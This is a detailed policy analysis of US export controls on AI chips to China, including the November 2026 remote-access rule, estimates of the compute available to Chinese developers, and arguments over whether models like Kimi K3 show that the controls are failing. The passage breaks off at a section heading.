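Moonshot could have had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, as Michael Kratsios alleged, without anybody breaking US law. Nvidia can't sell a GB300 to a Chinese company without a licence. But until 19 November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent one in a data centre outside China, because the US government did not count renting as an export. Which chips a Chinese developer can legally use depends on how it gets access to them, and the rules for most routes have changed several times since 2022.

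### How the rules work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, requires a licence to send China any chip whose performance is above a set threshold. This includes chips made outside the United States that depend on American technology, such as the Nvidia chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

A licence requirement is less strict than a ban because BIS can approve exports. It judges applications under a review policy that it announces in advance. Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses almost all of them, while under "case-by-case review" an applicant has a real chance of approval. BIS can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, even if the performance threshold stays the same.

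China is in Country Group D:5, a list of countries under a US arms embargo, and the rules generally treat Macau the same way. BIS also looks at where a buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, so an exporter needs a licence to supply a Singapore company owned by a Beijing one.

BIS measures a chip's power by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

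The bit length is how many binary digits the chip uses for each number. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840. It performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second, which gives the same TPP (1,980 × 8). The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, about 15 per cent of the H100's.

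| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Chips needed to reach 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 5,068 |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 990 | 15,840 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 334 |

TPP measures only arithmetic. When generating an answer, a chip often spends more time fetching the model's parameters from memory than calculating with them. The H20 can fetch about 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 3,350 for the H100, so for some of that work it is about as useful as an H100, despite having less than a sixth of its TPP. TPP is a better guide for training, where arithmetic matters more.

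### From October 2022 to May 2026

The first rule, in October 2022, required a licence for chips that scored at least 4,800 on essentially this measure and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. The A100, then Nvidia's most widely used AI chip, narrowly met both thresholds. Nvidia responded with the H800, whose slower links kept it below the second threshold, and sold it to China legally.

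BIS closed that gap in October 2023. The new rule kept the China-wide licence requirement and took effect on 17 November, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. It dropped the link-speed test, so the H800 now needed a licence. It also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A lower tier of restrictions began at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia then designed the H20 with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just below the 2,400 and 3.2 thresholds.

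In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for trusted countries. BIS also used it to control the weights of some advanced closed models for the first time. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally rescind it for another 18 months. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) describes the confusion that followed. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the announcement was itself a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress.

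US policy on the H20 changed twice in 2025. In April the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, which stopped sales. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. By then the Chinese government was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20.

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 in exchange for a 25 per cent fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Bureau of Industry and Security put this into effect on 15 January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to send chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The MI325X narrowly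 qualifies with a TPP of 20,912, while the B200 is far above the limit.

The exporter's total shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. That allowance stops growing once American buyers have all moved to newer chips. The exporter must also certify that the sales won't delay American orders, and an independent US laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The Chinese buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

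This easier review covered only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia. This difference makes some sense if the aim was to keep track of the chips, but it also gave Chinese companies a reason to rent chips abroad instead of buying them there.

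On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance saying that the licence requirement for companies with Chinese parents, which dated from 2023, still applied anywhere in the world. Some exporters had thought that the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule let them sell to such subsidiaries without a licence. BIS also said that "bona fide" data centre operators could keep using chips they already had, but it did not define the term.

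### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network is not an export. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, US controls therefore did not stop a foreign data centre from renting chips to customers who couldn't buy them. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) argued in June that BIS had no authority to require a licence for this and backed a bill to grant that authority. After the release of Kimi K3, the US government began mapping how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips overseas (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

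The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted in November without waiting for the bill. It attached a condition to the chips rather than redefining renting as an export. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip to have a licence if they know that it will go into a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing power to a Chinese company. The test of which companies count as Chinese is the same as before, so renting through a foreign subsidiary makes no difference. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS expects exporters and data centres to investigate who owns their customers.

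Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) in total. At 15,840 TPP per H100, that is about 758 H100s, or 334 B200s. At the efficiency DeepSeek achieved on V3, 758 H100s would need about five months to pre-train that model and 14 months to pre-train V4 Pro. A cluster at the threshold is therefore large enough for research and small models, but too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

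An operator has to add up the chips in data centres it has linked to work as one. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider whether to separate the computing they sell to Chinese customers. Small amounts of capacity at unconnected sites would be little use for pre-training, but could still run models for customers or generate practice attempts for reinforcement learning.

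BIS left some doubt about whether an operator should add its customers' computing power together. Its explanation of the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" in one sentence and for "companies" in another. An operator with two unrelated Chinese customers, each using 500 H100s, would be under the threshold if it counted them separately and over it if it added them together.

The duty to get a licence continues after the original sale. Suppose an operator in Norway buys 5,000 chips for European customers and a year later rents 1,000 B200s to a Chinese company. The owner or operator then needs a licence for the change of use, even if it had no part in the original export.

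The rule gave existing arrangements a short grace period. Operators already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence if they want to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". Certain shipments already in transit had 30 days. The rule took effect before BIS had received public comments, which it will accept until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals "significant but contestable", so companies may dispute whether everything they did before November was lawful.

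The second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS considers the risk of chips being diverted from these countries unusually high, and the commerce secretary can add other countries. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, so an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence. However, it would need a licence under the first part of the rule if it planned to rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese customer there.

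The first part also has an exemption, for "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. BIS exempted them because, it says, they don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption matters a lot to ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, which recommends videos on an enormous scale and also develops language models. The same chips can do both jobs, so an operator that relies on the exemption will need a way to tell which one its customer is using them for.

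The rule has two further limits. It applies to exports and to transfers abroad, so it appears not to cover chips in US data centres, which a Chinese company could still rent. BIS also reviews applications for remote access case by case, but in January it kept the presumption of denial for chips that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary would own. On paper, a Chinese company therefore has a better chance of using B200s in Norway if it rents them than if its subsidiary owns them.

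The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers working through third countries to use foreign factories, and formally repeals the Diffusion Rule.

ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that Nvidia is "no longer shipping" the H200, even though the administration had approved some sales to China. Nvidia's own policy has therefore closed a route that the January rule still leaves open.

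### Where the compute comes from

Export rules don't affect chips already in China, so Chinese developers still use those they bought before each limit took effect, such as the H800s used to train DeepSeek-V3. The H20 probably accounts for the largest number of these chips. In 2024 SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to sell more than a million H20s in China that year. By TPP, a million H20s equal about 150,000 H100s, though they are more useful than that for serving users. The sales forecast doesn't show how many of the chips went to AI developers or still work.

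Licences for the H200 reportedly allowed each customer to buy up to 75,000 chips, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, written in May 2026. If ten companies had each bought the maximum, they would have had 750,000 H200s, with the same TPP as 750,000 H100s. Actual deliveries may have been far lower, and Nvidia's halt has kept the total from rising. By contrast, there was no cap at the time on how many chips a customer could rent, including the Blackwell chips (the generation of the B200 and B300) that Nvidia could not sell to China at all.

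Smuggling is the hardest route to measure. It generally works through intermediaries, who buy chips in a country where sales are legal and hide their destination. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. The range is wide because the estimate relies on press reports and other partial evidence.

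The black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million by early November, Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. The price is only a rough guide to demand, since it could have risen because enforcement reduced the supply, because more buyers were looking for chips, or both. It also doesn't show how many racks were sold.

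Renting abroad has probably been the fastest-growing route. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (Авдеев, 2026) cites South China Morning Post figures that put China's remote access to foreign computing power at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own chips, renting a million H100s for a year would cost about $17.5 billion. That is plausible for the whole Chinese industry, given that Alibaba alone reported capital spending of $7.6 billion for the three months to September.

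The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October that remote access through overseas data centres could make up roughly a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. If the 2.8 million H100s are that same capacity, China's total would be about 8.4 million. Both forecasts predate the November rule, so they are now better read as estimates of the compute that the rule puts at risk. Nvidia had already begun to limit this access. According to Downing, it had imposed a 51 per cent non-Chinese quota on partners that rent out its chips overseas.

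The remaining route is chips that Chinese companies design themselves. Huawei's Ascend line is the best known, and its output depends partly on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. The United States has restricted sales of this memory to China since December 2024. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT, the leading Chinese maker, could produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. Each Ascend 910C needs eight stacks, so that would be enough for about 250,000 chips, and SemiAnalysis gave a range of 250,000 to 300,000. A 910C has roughly 80 per cent of an H100's TPP, so the year's output would equal 200,000 to 240,000 H100s in TPP.

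Huawei can exceed that forecast as long as it has imported memory in stock, and CXMT may do better or worse than SemiAnalysis expected. The forecast is useful mainly because it identifies memory as the limit on production. Counting only the processors Chinese factories can make would overstate production if there isn't enough memory to go with them.

Alibaba also designs chips. In September 2026 its chief executive called the new Zhenwu V900 the "most powerful" AI chip in China. That is a vendor's claim, and it doesn't cover how many of the chips Alibaba can make. Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* argues that China will accept weaker chips and higher electricity use in return for control over its supply. If so, comparing individual chips may understate what Chinese companies can do by using more of them, though each extra chip also needs memory and factory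 time.

| Route | Estimate in H100 equivalents | Main weakness of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| H20s sold in 2024 | About 150,000 | A sales forecast, and TPP undervalues the H20 |
| Licensed H200s | Up to 75,000 per customer | A ceiling, not a count of deliveries |
| Smuggling in 2024 | From 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand, of mixed types | Fragmentary evidence |
| Rental abroad in 2026 | About 1 million | Few public contracts, and made before the November rule |
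| Huawei chips with Chinese memory, 2026 | 200,000 to 240,000 | Excludes memory already in stock |

These figures can't be added up to get a total, because they cover different years, and some are for a year's supply while the rental estimate is for capacity in use. They also leave out several older purchases.

*Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), from Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China's economy, compares the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. In one modelled scenario, Washington enforces its controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, which raises the American advantage in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. If the American total stays the same, this means the measures halve the compute available to Chinese companies.

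This is broadly consistent with the Institute for Progress's estimate. If rental makes up a third of Chinese compute, smuggled chips and H200s would have to make up about a sixth for the loss to reach a half. The agreement is only approximate, because some of the chips China lost might go to American buyers instead, which would widen the ratio without any further loss to China.

For later years, the estimate depends mostly on how fast Chinese chip production grows. If export controls are strictly enforced, Rhodium puts the American compute advantage in 2030 at 17 times with slow growth and 5 times with fast growth. An estimate of China's future compute is therefore of little use without its assumption about domestic chip production.

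In 2025, Epoch AI catalogued about 500 large AI computing clusters from public information. About 75 per cent of their combined performance was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The catalogue covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners have good reason to avoid publicising their clusters. It also classified clusters by location rather than by user, so a cluster in Norway rented by a Chinese company would count towards Norway.

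### What records reveal about one company

National estimates can't show how many chips a particular developer has. DeepSeek could own a thousand chips or a hundred thousand without changing the Chinese total much. The best evidence about a single company is usually a document that someone had to produce for another purpose.

ByteDance's chips in Norway became public through such a document. Nscale, a British company that rents out AI computing power, filed to sell shares in the United States. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, reports that the filing did not mention ByteDance and that a supporting document listed a Singapore company called Spring only as a significant customer. Spring is a ByteDance subsidiary and provided 73 per cent of Nscale's revenue in 2025.

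Two thousand B200s come to 72 million TPP, six times the new rule's threshold and equal to about 4,500 H100s. If the arrangement is still running and the recommender exemption doesn't cover it, Nscale needs a licence by 17 February to continue. The filing does not show what ByteDance used the chips for, or what it rents from other companies.

Company filings are more likely to reveal a Chinese customer when the company renting out the compute is small. Companies that sell shares to the public generally have to disclose any customer that provides at least 10 per cent of their revenue, although they don't always have to name it. A Chinese developer's contract stands out in the accounts of a young company like Nscale, but the same contract would fall below that threshold at a company the size of Microsoft. A developer's absence from such filings is therefore weak evidence that it rents no compute.

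Earnings calls can confirm that a company depends on a particular way of getting compute without showing how much it gets that way. The day before the November rule took effect, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that everyone in China would have less advanced compute to work with, regardless of when they had started leasing or building capacity abroad. He added that the rule would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models. Executives sometimes blame outside events for delays, but Lau also had a reason to reassure shareholders and didn't. His statement is good evidence that Tencent had planned to train on chips outside China, though not of how many.

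Alibaba reported $7.6 billion of capital spending, which could have bought at most about 250,000 chips at $30,000 each. The real number must be much lower, since the money also pays for buildings, networks and equipment unrelated to AI. Capital spending also generally excludes the cost of renting compute by the hour, so a company can use more compute than its purchases suggest. Alibaba told investors that the new rule could affect some of its data centre plans abroad.

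Court cases offer firmer proof of smuggling, but they usually concern intermediaries. In December 2025, US prosecutors announced a case over at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s that a network had illegally exported or tried to export. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, or 4 per cent of the Center for a New American Security's middle estimate of the number smuggled in 2024. Such a case can establish that chips left for China, but it doesn't connect them to any model unless the evidence identifies the final customer.

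The government's Entity List, which names organisations that exporters can't supply without a licence, needs similarly careful interpretation. According to Rhodium, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies to it on 23 November. A listing shows that officials consider a company a risk, but it requires less proof than a conviction and isn't evidence against every customer the company had.

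A developer's technical report can link a model directly to the chips it was trained on if the developer names them, as DeepSeek did for V3. Such a report usually covers the cluster for one training run. It doesn't reveal whether the company owned the chips or how many others it had.

The public evidence on Moonshot is thinner than on ByteDance. Creative Strategies notes that Moonshot came close to its server limit and paused new subscriptions while it added capacity. That shows it was short of chips for serving customers, but it might have been using a large cluster for training at the same time. Kratsios's allegation concerns better chips but does not establish how Moonshot got them. Renting GB300s abroad from a company without a Chinese parent before K3 came out in July would generally have been legal under BIS's position at the time. If Moonshot had bought them, the seller would have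 needed a licence that BIS was very unlikely to grant.

A landlord's filing or a contract could settle the matter. From February 2027 the government should also know much more about arrangements like this one, because operators will have to describe their large Chinese customers when they apply for licences. Outsiders probably won't learn much from the applications, since US law generally keeps them confidential.

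## Whether chip controls make parity implausible

Moonshot has not said how many chips it has, but some people would reject its claims anyway because they think a company without legal access to the best American chips can't build a model as good as the American ones. Others think Kimi K3 is so good that the controls must have failed. Neither group considers how much a given shortage of chips weakens a model.

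### The argument that parity is impossible

The sceptical argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model needs a certain amount of training compute to reach the frontier.
2. Export controls keep Chinese developers below that amount.
3. Nothing else can replace the missing compute.
4. A Chinese claim of parity is therefore probably false.

More compute makes better models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that it allows developers to train larger models on more data, and puts the growth in compute for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. But the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. The report cites a 2024 study which found that better algorithms cut it by a factor of two to six each year. The amount of compute a frontier model needs therefore depends on the date, and outsiders don't know the current figure.

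There is good evidence that Chinese developers are short of chips. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups, had too little compute because of both the controls and a lack of money (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). But developers still appear to have some access to Nvidia chips. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, relays a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing Kimi K3. A commentary, *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion. At $30,000 each, that would be about 330,000 chips.

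A national chip shortage also only loosely limits the size of a single training run. If DeepSeek's chips ran as efficiently for V4 Pro as they had for V3, about 3,700 H800s could have finished V4 Pro's pre-training in 90 days. That is less than 0.4 per cent of the computing power Chinese companies were reportedly renting abroad in 2026, which was equivalent to a million H100s. Most of a country's chips are used for other work, and a company can move chips from that work to one very large run.

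The premise that nothing can replace compute is the weakest of the three. Chan reports that Chinese laboratories get more from each chip by using mixtures of experts, methods of relating distant parts of a long text that take less computation, and number formats with as few as four bits. He notes that very low precision can make a model worse. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) also describes efficient models and better software as Chinese responses to the controls, which it says raised the cost and uncertainty of AI development in China.

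A defender of the premise can reply that American laboratories can use the same methods. When DeepSeek publishes a way to train a model with half the compute, a company with five times as many chips can adopt it and still have five times as many chips. A shared improvement therefore helps the follower reach last year's frontier sooner, but to reach this year's, the follower needs an advantage the leader lacks. That could be a method it keeps secret, or distillation, since the leader has no stronger model to copy.

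Even if all three premises were true, they would count mainly against a claim of general parity with the newest American model. They would be much weaker evidence against a claim to match Claude at web design, or to match a model that is six months old. The argument supports the conclusion that Chinese models lag, but how far they lag depends on numbers the premises don't include.

### How many months a shortage costs

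Suppose an American developer trains a new model today with 100 units of compute, and a Chinese developer has 20. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year. At that rate, training an equally good model would take 33 units after a year and about 19 after 18 months. The Chinese developer would therefore match the American model about 18 months later.

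If the leader has R times as much compute, and the compute needed falls by a factor of a each year, the general formula is

lag in years = ln R / ln a

For a developer with a fifth of the leader's compute, that gives a lag of ln 5 / ln 3, or 1.46 years. The same formula can convert a lag into a share of the leader's compute. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by eight months. Over that time, the compute requirement falls from 100 units to 48, so the lag corresponds to about half the leader's compute.

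These results depend heavily on the assumed rate of progress, and researchers disagree about that rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched an older model's ability with less compute. It found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10, but it calls this method "quite unreliable". Moonshot's claim that K2's methods would need 2.5 times as many operations as K3's suggests a slower rate, because the two models came out about a year apart. That is a vendor's figure, and it may leave out gains from better data.

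The calculation also assumes that the Chinese developer has the same 20 units throughout the wait, but real developers keep adding chips. If the developer's compute grows by a factor of g each year, the lag becomes ln R / (ln a + ln g). The last column of the table uses fivefold annual growth, the rate that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for the largest runs.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Lag with a fifth of the leader's compute | Share of compute that fits an eight-month lag | Lag with a fifth, if the follower's compute grows fivefold a year |
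|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 28 months | 63% | 8 months |
| 3 times | 18 months | 48% | 7 months |
| 6 times | 11 months | 30% | 6 months |
| 10 times | 8 months | 22% | 5 months |

Fivefold annual growth in compute is probably too fast for a Chinese developer. V4 Pro used about three times as much compute as V3 and came out 16 months later, so compute grew about 2.2 times a year. At that rate, with efficiency improving threefold a year, a developer with a fifth of the leader's compute would be about ten months behind. Most measured lags are shorter, between two and eight months, but the difference is not large enough to require a special explanation.

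The growth of Chinese compute therefore matters as much as its current level. In the table's second row, a developer that can keep expanding its compute is 7 months behind, and one that can't is 18 months behind. Losing chips it already has would put it further behind. In Rhodium Group's scenario, strict enforcement roughly halves the compute available to Chinese companies. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer needs 7.6 months to make up for losing half its chips.

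The formula assumes that efficiency improves smoothly and reaches every developer at once. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives reasons to doubt both. It estimates that training became about 3,360 times as efficient by 2023, and that a factor of 352 came from one change, the switch from an older network design to the transformer, which all the models in this debate use. It also finds that the size of such gains depends on how much compute a developer has, so a large developer may get more out of a new method than a small one. American laboratories keep many methods secret, so followers may not be able to use them until months later.

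### What could make the lag shorter than expected

If outsiders think a Chinese developer has a fifth of the leader's compute, and its model is only three months behind, several things could explain the difference:

- The developer has more chips than outsiders think, because it rented, smuggled or stockpiled them.
- It put a larger share of its chips into one training run than its American rival did.
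- Its methods are more efficient than the leader's, or efficiency is improving faster than threefold a year everywhere.
- It trained on the leader's outputs.
- The American company released its model long after finishing it.
- The test is contaminated or too easy.

These explanations have different consequences for policy. Smuggled chips would mean the controls leak. More efficient methods would mean the controls work as designed but matter less than their supporters hoped. A faulty test would mean the lag is longer than it appears.

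Analysts disagree about which explanation matters most. In *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*, Osmonbekov (2026) found some who thought the companies' efficiency was part of the explanation, along with distillation. Chan had similarly argued in April that the distillation campaigns were serious, but that copying can improve a model only so far and Chinese laboratories' published research contains real innovations.

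### The argument that the controls have failed

The opposite argument also has premises:

1. The purpose of the controls is to stop Chinese developers from building strong models.
2. If the controls worked, a model like Kimi K3 would not exist.
3. K3 exists, so the controls have failed.

The first premise overstates what the controls are for. Chan says they aim to keep American technology away from China's military and to keep American models ahead. A Chinese model that is strong but several months behind is compatible with the second aim. Some people did expect the controls to hold China years behind, as the premise assumes, and the measured lags show they were wrong.

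Chip controls could be working even though K3 exists, because K3 might have been better without them. Suppose a model is eight months behind the frontier but would have been two months behind if its developer could have bought any chip it wanted. The controls would then have delayed the developer by six months, even though the model is strong. These figures are invented, and nobody can observe the real ones, because there is no China without controls to compare with.

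Differences in spending make the comparison harder still. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Chan, or roughly $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, more than four times Alibaba's planned annual spending. Alibaba would probably have had less compute than Microsoft even without the export controls, so supporters of the controls can't credit them with the whole lag.

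The argument also ignores the delay before controls take effect. Chinese companies kept the chips they had bought before each limit, and until November 2026 they could legally rent more abroad. If The Information is right about K3, the model is evidence of a large gap in the rules, which BIS then tried to close, rather than of what a Chinese laboratory can do without advanced American chips. The next few releases will also be weak evidence because, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out, chip controls may slow the training of future models but can't stop a laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained.

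A strong model shows only that its developer had enough compute to train that model. A laboratory also needs chips for failed experiments, small-scale tests of new designs, and serving customers. The $5.6 million training cost given for DeepSeek-V3 covered none of these. A developer short of chips will probably protect its main training run and cut back elsewhere. The first signs of a shortage would then be fewer new ideas, slower service and longer waits between models, which benchmarks don't measure.

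Nvidia can use a strong Chinese model to argue that controls don't work, and Anthropic can use the same model to argue that they need to go further, so the model's scores don't settle which company is right. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic called for tighter controls in July, arguing that Chinese rivals were closing the gap quickly through distillation.

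### What the controls predict

If the controls hold Chinese developers back, their models should continue to lag behind Western ones, do well at a narrower range of tasks, come with limits on how much customers can use them, and be released more slowly.

Every outside estimate for 2026 still puts the best Chinese model behind the best American one in general ability. Export controls would be expected to produce a steady lag, but so would Chinese labs having less money. A change in the lag would be more informative. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. That would be a clear increase from Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of about three months on the Artificial Analysis index, but hardly a change from the eight months V4 Pro was already behind by CAISI's method. Testing the warning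 in 2027 will require using the same measure before and after.

Narrower ability is also consistent with a shortage of chips. GLM-5.2 was weak at recalling facts, an ability that seems to depend on training compute more than coding does, and Kimi K3 was weak at developing exploits. But a company with plenty of chips would produce the same pattern if it chose its training data to do well on popular tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a strong American model on simulated network attacks within months of K3's poor result, so at least one of the gaps was not a lasting effect of scarce compute.

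The evidence is mixed on whether computing capacity limits the use of Chinese models. Moonshot paused new subscriptions as it neared its server limit. Alibaba expects its cloud growth to slow over the coming year and return to its previous pace in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Tencent's president, Martin Lau, was more optimistic, telling investors that Chinese chips can fully support Tencent's models because the models are so efficient, as Eastmoney's *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值 已通过国内供应链增加算力* (2026) reports. Tencent's cloud revenue grew 35 per cent in the three months to September, which suggests it wasn't turning customers away, but that quarter ended before the November rule and so can't show the rule's effect.

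Until the autumn, the prediction of slower releases looked wrong. Z.ai and Moonshot each released two models between June and October. Tencent had put out a major version of its Hunyuan model every two months on average in 2026, according to ifeng's *腾讯：受芯片限制，下一代模型训练需更长时间* (2026).

In November, Lau warned of a delay to Tencent's next model. Cornelißen relays reports that Z.ai had moved its target for releasing GLM-5.5 from November to the end of the year, and that the release might slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. If Moonshot lost all its computing power abroad, the interval between its flagship models could grow from six months to twelve or more, which would put Kimi K4 in mid-2027.

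Lau's statement is the best of this evidence because he made it on the record. The details about Z.ai and Moonshot come from unnamed insiders, and most of those details are forecasts. The November rule can't fully explain why Z.ai missed its November date, since the rule took effect on the 19th and exempted existing rentals for 90 days. Nvidia's own limits on overseas rental came earlier and may have contributed.

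American laboratories were making distillation harder at the same time. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, relays a Reuters report that Moonshot switched to Google and Meta models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. If Kimi K4 is late, the cause could be fewer chips, lost access to Claude's answers, or both. Tencent may be a cleaner test of the chip controls if it relied less on American models, but nobody has established that it did.

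The evidence should be better by mid-2027. If by then Z.ai, Moonshot and Tencent have all released new flagship models at their old pace, and outside tests show the same lag as in 2026, it will be hard to argue that losing rented chips mattered much. If releases have slowed and the lag has grown by several months on the same measure, the controls will be the leading explanation.

### Whether AI-assisted research will widen the gap

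Some of the strongest evidence that the lag could grow concerns American progress. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's staff worked with the company's internal data for eleven weeks and estimated that it was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

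Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

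If the best models help build their successors, the company that has them extends its lead. Using models this way also takes chips, because thousands of research agents use computing power all day. Chinese laboratories have capable models to use for this, but less hardware to run them on.

If the American pace doubled, the gap in ability would widen faster than the lag in months. Suppose a Chinese developer is eight months behind while both sides gain 700 points a year on CAISI's scale, which makes the gap 467 points. If the American pace doubles to 1,400 points a year and the Chinese pace stays at 700, the gap after a year is 1,167 points, two and a half times as large. The lag grows only to ten months, because the American side now gains more points each month. After two years the lag is 16 months.

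One objection is that AI assistance didn't cause the speed-up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the forum writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have gone through the same change later. If so, Chinese developers could go through it as well. DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, was only 130 days behind the closed frontier in Raschka's comparison. METR found that non-AI factors probably played a part in late 2025, so the disagreement is mainly about what has happened since. Outsiders can't easily settle it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

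OpenAI's progress has accelerated too, at least in pre-training. OpenAI published a measure of how badly 13 of its base models predict unseen text from the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that this error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation than AI-assisted research, suggesting that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of saved-up research and unused computing capacity at once.

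That explanation would make a continued sevenfold pace unlikely, because a company can use up a backlog only once. It would not be good news for Chinese developers, though. OpenAI could catch up so quickly because it had the chips to scale up several times within months, and a lab that is losing its rented chips can't do that.

METR's finding is a good reason to expect a wider gap in 2027, but it doesn't measure one. It covers one American company on tasks with clear answers, and nobody has done a similar study inside a Chinese laboratory. A parity claim made in 2027 should therefore start from a somewhat lower probability than one made in 2026.

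### Whether the controls speed up Chinese chips

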